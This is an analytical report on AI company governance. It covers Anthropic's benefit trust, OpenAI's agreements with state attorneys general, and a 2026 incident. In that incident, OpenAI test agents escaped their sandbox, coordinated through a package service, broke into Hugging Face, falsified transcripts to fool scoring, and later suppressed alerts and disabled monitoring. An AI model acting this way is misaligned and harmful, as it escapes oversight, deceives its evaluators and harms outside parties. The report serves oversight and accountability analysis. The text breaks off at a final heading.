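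The offering changes who could overrule the trust. In 2024 the worry was about large investors, especially Amazon and Google, which had supplied most of the $7 billion Anthropic had raised in the previous year. Under the new structure, the strategic partners' Class N shares normally carry no votes. All the Class A stockholders together have 49.9% of the general vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so outside investors cannot outvote the founders. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it is now the founders and employees, acting together, who can overrule the trust.

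That is a real improvement for anyone who mainly feared that investors would force Anthropic to cut corners. The founders have a record of giving up some revenue for safety, and they have pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity. But the founders, including Dario Amodei, also run the company. They will have the largest say in whether the trust keeps its powers, even though the trustees are supposed to check their decisions. They also have a financial interest. Each founder holds between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, including some options, worth roughly $17 billion to $19 billion at the price range that Anthropic set in November. Employees might restrain the founders, though OpenAI's staff used their influence in 2023 to bring their chief executive back.

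### Appointments and independence

The trust was slow to gain a majority on the board. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trustees would elect most of the board within four years, and it announced in 2026 that they had done so by appointing Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Until then, the founders and investors held the majority while Anthropic grew from a start-up into a leading AI developer. Anthropic had planned a gradual transfer because it reasoned that a young company works better with simple governance and that checks matter more as its effects on society grow. That reasoning explains the schedule, but not the vacancy among the trust's seats later in 2026. The offering fixes how many seats the trust can fill but doesn't require the trustees to fill them quickly.

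Critics also question the trustees' expertise. The first five included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, the AI safety group from which METR grew. Anthropic's prospectus still lists AI safety first among the subjects its trustees should know. Of the four trustees in October, Shah works in global health, Fontaine in national security, Bernanke in economics and Stubbs in physics. Mowshowitz considers them a good governance body but not an AI safety body. An economist or a physicist can ask hard questions about weak evidence, and Stubbs has written about whether other scientists can reproduce research that relies on AI. But the trustees must approve reviewers who know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead, and it would help if one of the trustees had run such tests.

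Trustees may also be influenced by the prospect of a job at Anthropic. Cuéllar was a trustee for about seven months before he became the company's first chief global affairs officer, and Anthropic announced his resignation from the trust and his new job together. He may have been entirely independent until he left. But even if trustees can't own shares, they can still hope for a well-paid job at the company, which gives them a reason to avoid offending the people who might offer one. Anthropic already has strict conflict-of-interest rules for the outsiders who review its risk reports. A waiting period before a trustee could join the company would be a simple addition to the trust's rules.

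### Who can hold the trustees to their duty

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can enforce it in court, so its founding document has to say who can. According to Morley and colleagues, the LTBT agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. Counsel present this right and the one-year terms, which make trustees face their colleagues' judgement every year, as accountability to balance the trustees' independence. Trustees who choose their own successors and have so much power over such a valuable company need to answer to someone.

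The enforcers may want to correct only some of the trustees' mistakes. If the trustees used their powers aggressively and Anthropic lost a profitable launch as a result, stockholders could argue that the trustees had neglected the commercial half of the trust's purpose, and they would have a financial reason to sue. If the trustees instead stopped reading the risk reports, the people at risk would mostly be outside the company, while Anthropic and its stockholders might be content. New investors who buy shares in the offering will become stockholders too, but few will own enough to qualify as enforcers, and owning shares gives them no special reason to act for the public.

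## OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

Only Anthropic and its larger, long-standing stockholders can sue its trustees for neglecting their duties. OpenAI's parent organisation is a charity, so public officials can sue its directors on the same grounds. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose a restructuring of OpenAI. In return, OpenAI made about 20 commitments (the restructuring agreements), several of which let the attorneys general continue to monitor it.

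### Why OpenAI needed the states' consent

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and capped what investors could earn. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, a funding deal in late 2024 made that arrangement hard to keep. Investors put in $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary business without the caps.

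That December OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation (PBC) run all its operations while a separate nonprofit gave money to health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of OpenAI's critics, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with no say over safety.

The attorneys general had a say in OpenAI's recapitalization because a charity must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and this charity's most valuable assets were its control of OpenAI and its claim on future profits. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state, even if they incorporated elsewhere. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*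 (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Bonta's office investigated for a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

Under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave its nonprofit in control. That month, in response to a petition from critics, OpenAI (2025) assured California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". MLex (2025) reported that in September, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, the two attorneys general warned OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that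 they would enforce this requirement.

The restructuring left a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a PBC, OpenAI Group, which builds and sells the models. The Foundation received 26% of the Group's stock, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft received 27%. The Foundation's power over the Group's board comes from a special class of stock, Class N, and doesn't depend on the 26%. Fortune (2026) confused ownership with control when it described the Foundation as having given up 74% of its control.

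EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, had argued that the charity's assets should go to an independent nonprofit, and LAist mentions Blue Cross of California as the precedent. An independent charity would have had the money but probably not the power to stop a release. The attorneys general kept that power inside OpenAI, so somebody has to keep checking whether the Foundation uses it.

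### What OpenAI promised

California's agreement is a signed memorandum, which the California Department of Justice (2025) published in full. Delaware attached a very similar list of commitments to a statement of no objection. The commitments most important for later review all have limits.

| What OpenAI agreed to | Where the commitment stops |
|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors, and it can remove them. | Other stockholders can also remove directors, by a two-thirds vote. |
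| On safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. | The rule does not explicitly cover other subjects, such as lobbying. |
| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safeguards and halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. | OpenAI has not published the documents that set out the committee's full powers. |
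| The Group publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. | The agreement sets no date and does not specify the contents. |
| Senior Group staff are available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. | OpenAI does not promise meetings with the SSC. |
| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the Group or weaker rights for itself. | The attorney general gets notice but no stated veto. |
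| The Foundation pays for experts to advise California's attorney general. | It pays only for reviews of transactions that need the 21 days' notice. |

The Foundation's notice to California does not count until it includes all the material facts, which makes the notice rule stricter than it looks. California also gets notice before either headquarters leaves the state. The last row shows that the state is better equipped to review OpenAI's structure than its conduct. Bonta can hire specialists at the Foundation's expense if OpenAI wants to change who controls it, but the agreement gives him only regular meetings, and no such budget, for judging the quality of its safety testing.

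The stockholders' power to remove directors is a smaller worry. They can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation appoints the replacements. If every common stockholder votes and the Foundation uses its 26% to oppose a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for it. That might happen in a crisis, when directors who put the mission first would be most likely to anger investors.

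The Group also had to publish the OpenAI Charter, which promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and help it. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is not in the Group's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding. OpenAI can pass a compliance review of this commitment just by leaving the Charter on its website.

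### The committee that can halt a release

In November 2025 the SSC had four members. They included the chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command. Sam Altman had left the committee the year before. Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed its existing powers. He wouldn't say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

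Six months later, Kolter testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that the company had never pushed back.

Kolter's testimony that the committee requested delays is better evidence of influence over launches than anything public about Anthropic's trustees. But in the published testimony he doesn't identify the models, explain the concerns or date the delays. The committee had its powers by September 2024, so it may have requested one or both delays before the agreements existed. Kolter also said the committee "requested" delays, while under the agreement it can "require" them. The difference hasn't mattered so far because OpenAI went along, and outsiders can't know what would happen if it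 refused.

The extent of the committee's power inside the company is also unclear. The agreement gives it oversight of how OpenAI develops and deploys models and an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. It explicitly mentions halting a release, but not halting any other activity. The details are in a September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the Foundation and the Group. OpenAI promised to give Bonta the contract but has published neither document. This matters because the models that broke into Hugging Face, an AI hosting platform, in July 2026 were still in testing, so there was no release to halt. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation of the incident, but has not disclosed whether the committee knew about earlier warning signs.

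In its September 2026 review of the agreements, Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI had last updated its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, although the company had promised to review it at least once a year. The framework therefore left out the Safety and Security Committee's power to stop a release and still described OpenAI as it was before the restructuring.

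The coalition's biggest concern about the committee is staffing. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the Foundation has no publicly known staff to help oversee the Group. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for its grants, and still had no chief executive in September. OpenAI announced in March that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in areas such as curing diseases and helping society withstand AI's risks. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the Group "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to describe the Foundation's whole role. Still, the description is odd, because the Foundation is supposed to be able to overrule the Group on safety.

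Under the agreement, the Group must provide, free of charge, any people and technology the Foundation reasonably requests for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could therefore be short of staff because the Foundation never requested any, even if the Group kept its promises. That would be more troubling than a refusal by the Group, because more money or a court order wouldn't fix it.

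In September 2026 the committee gained an AI safety specialist, the former Anthropic trustee Paul Christiano. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) gives subjective estimates of the risk that AI development leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control: 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Christiano thought the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and he joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", though the SSC has so far given the public little to verify.

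### The same directors on both boards

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have at least one director besides Kolter who sits only on the Foundation's board. Christiano met that requirement when he joined seven weeks before the deadline. The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both its board and the for-profit company's.

The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to rewrite its corporate governance guidelines, but nine of the 11 people who consider the request may already have approved it as directors of the Group. If Kolter and Christiano object and nobody else changes their mind, they would lose by nine votes to two. The Foundation's power to dismiss the Group's directors has the same weakness, because most of the people who would vote on a dismissal are themselves directors of the Group.

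In principle, safety decisions should create the least conflict for directors, because the mission-only rule gives them the same duty in both roles. A director who follows it has no divided loyalty. But OpenAI has not published which decisions count as safety decisions. A contract with the Pentagon, for example, is both a sale and a choice about how people will use a powerful model. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose whether the SSC reviewed the Pentagon contract it signed in February 2026.

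The advantage of the overlap is that directors who attend the Group's meetings know what is going on there. Kolter has a separate right to attend all of them and to receive the information that the Group's directors get, but the agreement promises Christiano no such access. OpenAI agreed to train the other nine every year in their duties to each organisation, using outside lawyers and the Group's own chief compliance officer.

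Many directors also have business interests that depend on OpenAI or its market. Not For Private Gain counted six among the ten directors who served before Christiano joined. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead Nubank and BNY, two banks that are also customers. The agreement requires most of the Group's directors to be independent, but lets the Group's board decide who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI easily complies if only employees count as not independent.

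The overlap makes such ties matter more, because few directors are left to question a deal. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements, reports that about two months after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally held shares. EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate the contract, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. A personal stake doesn't prove that the deal was bad for OpenAI, which needs a great many chips, but an independent board would want to know who approved it and whether those three stayed out of the decision.

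The Foundation has its own financial incentive, because it will receive additional shares if the Group's stock rises at least tenfold in value within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC toward speed. Such an effect would be hard to show in any single decision, but the incentive conflicts with the purpose of a committee whose most important power is to make the company wait.

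OpenAI's planned stock market listing will test whether the Foundation keeps control of the company. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that OpenAI filed paperwork in June 2026 but now plans to list in 2027. A public prospectus would have to explain the rights of each class of stock, as Anthropic's did, and might also show whether the SSC's contract survives.

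### Two outside checks of the first year

The September 2026 review by Not For Private Gain is the more careful of two public attempts to check OpenAI's compliance. Its five signatories work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. One of them, Nathan Calvin, also criticised Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy. The coalition opposed OpenAI's original plan and still regards the restructuring as a loss for the public, so the signatories are not neutral, but they give a reason for every verdict and credit OpenAI where they can.

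They divided the agreements into 20 commitments, leaving out standard contract terms and the right to hire experts.

| Verdict | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; the Foundation's Class N stock; an unchanged mission; publication of the Charter; the SSC's power to require safeguards |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Foundation directors' duties; charitable assets in California; the Foundation's approval of major changes; the SSC's status and contract; its chair's access; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice; annual training |
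| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule; staff and resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second Foundation-only director; the annual report |

The reviewers could only presume that OpenAI had kept eight of the 20 commitments, the largest group. Another was uncertain, so they had no direct evidence of compliance or of a breach for nine commitments, or 45%. The presumption is often reasonable, because nobody would expect a company to announce that its directors had attended a training session. But the eight also include the commitments that make continuing review possible, which cover the meetings with the attorneys general, the SSC's contract and its chair's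 access to information.

The five "compliant" verdicts are also less reassuring than they sound. Anyone can check four of them against an office address, corporate filings and a website. The fifth depends on Kolter's testimony, which became public only because Musk sued.

The three "potentially noncompliant" verdicts don't establish a breach either. OpenAI's security failures, especially the one in July, led the reviewers to doubt that it had followed the mission-only rule. But directors who care only about the mission can still make a serious mistake. To prove a breach of that rule, someone would need minutes, messages or testimony showing that directors had weighed stockholders' interests. The verdict on resources depends on what the Foundation asked for, and the verdict on independent directors depends on a definition that the agreement leaves to the Group's board.

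Christiano's appointment has since settled one of the two undetermined items in OpenAI's favour. The other is the annual report, which OpenAI does not appear to have published by early December 2026, 13 months after the restructuring. OpenAI could argue that "at least annually" doesn't set a date for the first report, but the natural reading is that it is late. This matters because the report is the only regular account that OpenAI owes to the public as well as to the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain had suggested eight topics for the report, including how the SSC had used its powers, what resources it had and how the company had told it about safety incidents.

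The *OpenAI Report Card* appeared around the first anniversary of the agreements. EyesOnOpenAI probably wrote it, because the report card refers to a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its own, and the coalition sent him one that month. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also dismisses Christiano's appointment as a last-minute public relations move. That seems harsh, since he arrived seven weeks early and has very relevant experience.

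The Report Card is less reliable on safety. It says OpenAI dropped safety from its mission, and OpenAI did remove the word "safely" from the mission statement in a tax form covering 2024. But the agreement protects the mission as stated in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, not the summary in a tax form, and Not For Private Gain found that the mission in the certificate hasn't changed since the restructuring. The Report Card also says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, though the details it gives spread the closures over roughly two years. It also says the agreement requires the Foundation to staff the SSC properly, but the agreement doesn't explicitly require this and only gives the Foundation the right to ask the Group for help. The Report Card does show that many people distrust OpenAI's arrangements, but a compliance reviewer has to work from the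 agreement's exact wording.

### What the attorneys general can do about a breach

California's agreement sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It doesn't specify a fine or any automatic consequence for a missed report or a late appointment, so Bonta would have to ask a judge for a remedy. Neither he nor OpenAI can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

He and Jennings also have their ordinary powers over charities. In principle, they could act if the Foundation's directors kept Group board members who were undermining the mission, or if the SSC allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. But these powers mainly cover the Foundation, because the Group is a business. The Foundation also has less control over the Group than it had over OpenAI's earlier subsidiary. The two officials therefore gained specific promises to enforce but lost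 some influence over the company's everyday decisions.

Bonta's most drastic option would be to reopen the deal. He agreed not to object on the condition that the information OpenAI gave him was accurate and complete, and he reserved all his rights. EyesOnOpenAI argues that the unresolved conflicts are a potential liability for investors until he intervenes. But undoing the restructuring would be extremely disruptive now that new investors have bought in, and a court might well prefer a narrower remedy.

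Neither attorney general appears to have gone to court over the agreements so far, but both have investigated OpenAI over the July incident. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and issued a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. At the end of September he said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cheng's (2026) *Rob Bonta*. Delaware served its own subpoena, according to Baker's (2026) *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

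On November 16 Bonta sued both the Foundation and the Group. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not charity law or the restructuring agreement. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had been transparent and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

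Bonta has not explained why he chose unfair competition law, but the choice makes sense. It lets him seek civil penalties, which the agreement does not mention, and he can apply it directly to the Group. Enforcing the mission-only rule would instead require him to prove what directors were thinking.

The complaint also raises doubts about a commitment that Not For Private Gain had presumed OpenAI was keeping. OpenAI promised to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations in connection with their regular meetings. A year later his lawyers alleged that it had answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested that allegation, and OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. But if the allegation is true, the meetings did not give the state what it needed when something went badly wrong, and Bonta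 had to use powers he had before he signed the agreement.

The suit also puts him in an awkward position, because the Foundation is one of the defendants and any penalty it paid would come out of the charitable assets he is supposed to protect.

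## The Hugging Face incident: review set off by a failure

The incident behind Bonta's lawsuit began in July 2026 as a routine test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It relied on a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

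Some of the exercises were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and ended up breaking into the hosting platform Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and 700 that joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI's software would score their answers. They copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and Hugging Face found that they had opened five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

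### Warning signs and decisions

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. The "package service" is a system that supplied the agents with software.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed and became a message board. | Nothing |
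| May 26 | Some used the package service to reach the internet. | Around this time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. |
| June 26–27 | They gained administrator access to the package service. | After an alert, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not have to stop. |
| July 4–6 | They overloaded the service until it failed. | Responders found the takeover and rebuilt the service. |
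| July 7–8 | They got back onto the internet. | It restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. |
| July 11–13 | They broke into Hugging Face. | Nothing |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data. |
| July 19–21 | They took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. | It received an alert on July 19, made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20 and told the public on July 21. |

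For a governance reviewer, June 27 is probably the most important date. Responders knew then that the agents were using the package service as a message board. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board when the service failed a week later. The company therefore restarted its tests without its leaders knowing what their colleagues had found. This is a good example of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands.

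### OpenAI's own inquiry

OpenAI had better access than anyone else, and its technical report is 37 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The report describes in detail what the agents did, but gives much less detail about what people decided. OpenAI doesn't identify who approved the restart on July 7, and it left the question of how it handles such incidents to a separate review that was still going on.

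In the technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, OpenAI wrote that they "should" have done so. The company also admitted in the summary that weaknesses in how it escalated warning signs contributed to the incident.

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. But CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, and American companies can often keep such work confidential in court, so CrowdStrike's conclusions may never become public.

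OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release under the restructuring agreements, was responsible for overseeing the inquiry. The committee hasn't published any findings. In the technical report, OpenAI states that the inquiry and the repairs went through its usual safety governance, which consists of the SSC and an internal Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards to management. OpenAI doesn't describe anything that either body asked for or changed. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, two days after publishing the report, according to Not For Private Gain. If the committee had doubts, it had good reason to raise them before the restart, but outsiders can't tell whether it had any.

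### Six days for METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

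Wijk and colleagues had generous access, but to a narrow subject. OpenAI set seven questions and limited the inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13. The reviewers could not look into the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's systems, the company's investigation or its planned repairs. The period included June 27 and July 7, but their job was to explain what the agents did on those dates, not why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue.

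The team found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated had some false entries. All the tampering the team saw was small in scale and meant to fool the scoring software. Still, it should worry anyone who reviews AI systems, because transcripts were the main evidence in this inquiry and will probably be the main evidence in the next one.

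The team could not question the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. The team had a lot to read and little time, so it relied heavily on AI, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyze the transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself played a minor part in the attack. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong pointed out a footnote about one of these AI analysts, which had described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the agent was being malicious and deceptive.

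OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the team's private report to OpenAI had over 100. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

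One LessWrong commenter argued that nobody should call such a report independent, and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US agency that investigates plane crashes. That seems too harsh on the findings, since OpenAI expanded the team's access when asked and the authors stand by their conclusions, but it is a fair criticism of the terms of the investigation. METR had wanted a broader one. In late July it urged AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate how training produced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI left out the training incidents of May and June, which an investigation of that kind would have covered.

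### What public officials have demanded

On August 3 the attorneys general of 15 states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They had no inside access and relied on news reports and the two companies' statements. They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, including any complaints or recommendations about safeguards for its tests, and to protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop this kind of testing until it could show that it could run such tests responsibly.

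The demand about records matters most, because a court can punish a company that destroys evidence before a lawsuit. The request to stop testing had no legal force by itself, and complying would have deprived OpenAI of tests it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI had already shut down ExploitGym by then. The 15 officials do not appear to have published any findings.

California has got further. Bonta said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting. Unlike METR, he could demand documents, and he served his subpoena on September 30. Xinhua reported that, according to his complaint of November 16, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly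 disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these 80 cases are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. But some may have been serious. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack.

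No court has ruled on any of this. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by the Foundation and one by the Group, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A judge could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The orders Bonta wants would probably matter more, because a court could require safeguards that OpenAI is now free to drop.

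The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) first reported the subpoenas in *Scoop* on October 15, and the FTC confirmed them, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing and privacy material. An anonymous source said the FTC also plans to question top executives and to send demands to other AI companies later. The FTC has announced no findings.

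Consumer protection law focuses these inquiries on whether a company misled people about its safety practices. This is close to a compliance review, which a developer that promised very little would pass more easily. But Bonta's public nuisance claim calls for a judge to weigh the potential harm from unsafe testing against the testing's social value, so a court may have to carry out something like an adequacy review.

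### The Preparedness Framework's missed update

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The April 2025 text does not specify the Critical safeguards, which OpenAI intended to add before any model reached that threshold.

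OpenAI's promised yearly review was due by April 2026. OpenAI had promised only to review the framework and "potentially" update it, so it may have done the review privately and left the text unchanged. If so, the review wasn't very thorough, because it left the outdated description of the company in place.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, partly because it mostly covers models that customers use, while the older one also covers internal models. That difference soon mattered, because the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack was one OpenAI never meant to release.

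The missing safeguards became urgent in August. On August 7 OpenAI determined that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company promised to "evolve" the framework. On September 1 it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model, and launched it two days later.

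OpenAI released Astra with tighter isolation, monitoring and access controls. *Not For Private Gain* objects that the company improvised these measures as it needed them instead of taking them from a standard written in advance. Without such a standard, a compliance reviewer would have had nothing to compare the measures with.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its framework by early December 2026, 20 months after the last one. In early November, the latest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page included a system for stopping AI workloads and new protections for teenagers, but no revised framework. The Associated Press reported that when Bonta sued, OpenAI's spokesperson listed several improvements, including a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. This other framework could fill part of the gap, but it does not replace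 the update OpenAI promised.

### What OpenAI changed and who has checked it

OpenAI changed its operations more, and faster, than its policy. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the newest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until late August. It also put stronger barriers around code that models write and began to monitor all reinforcement learning and tests in which its more capable models use tools. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

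The new system was soon tested. On September 20, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as reported in ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The barriers had failed again, but this time OpenAI noticed and stopped, whereas in the spring its agents had continued for weeks after an internal team first saw them on the internet.

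In November, OpenAI described further measures in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The company also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next use. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before it goes to the public. The first review matters because staff may use a model for months before its release.

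No outsider appears to have publicly confirmed that any of these changes works. METR and Redwood could not examine the repairs, and CrowdStrike's advice is private. METR lists an exercise in which it tried to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, but the listing has no date, so the exercise may have come before the changes.

OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying records of the July attack. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI knew what the system had to find, and had used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitors when searching old records. The September breach is better evidence because OpenAI hadn't seen it in advance, though the account of it is still OpenAI's own.

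An outside test would be especially useful because agents can target the monitoring itself. Bonta notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Safety cases would be easier for outsiders to check. METR has already shown with Anthropic's risk reports that a few researchers can find serious flaws in a written argument, but OpenAI would have to let researchers read its safety cases.

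### Anthropic's three incidents

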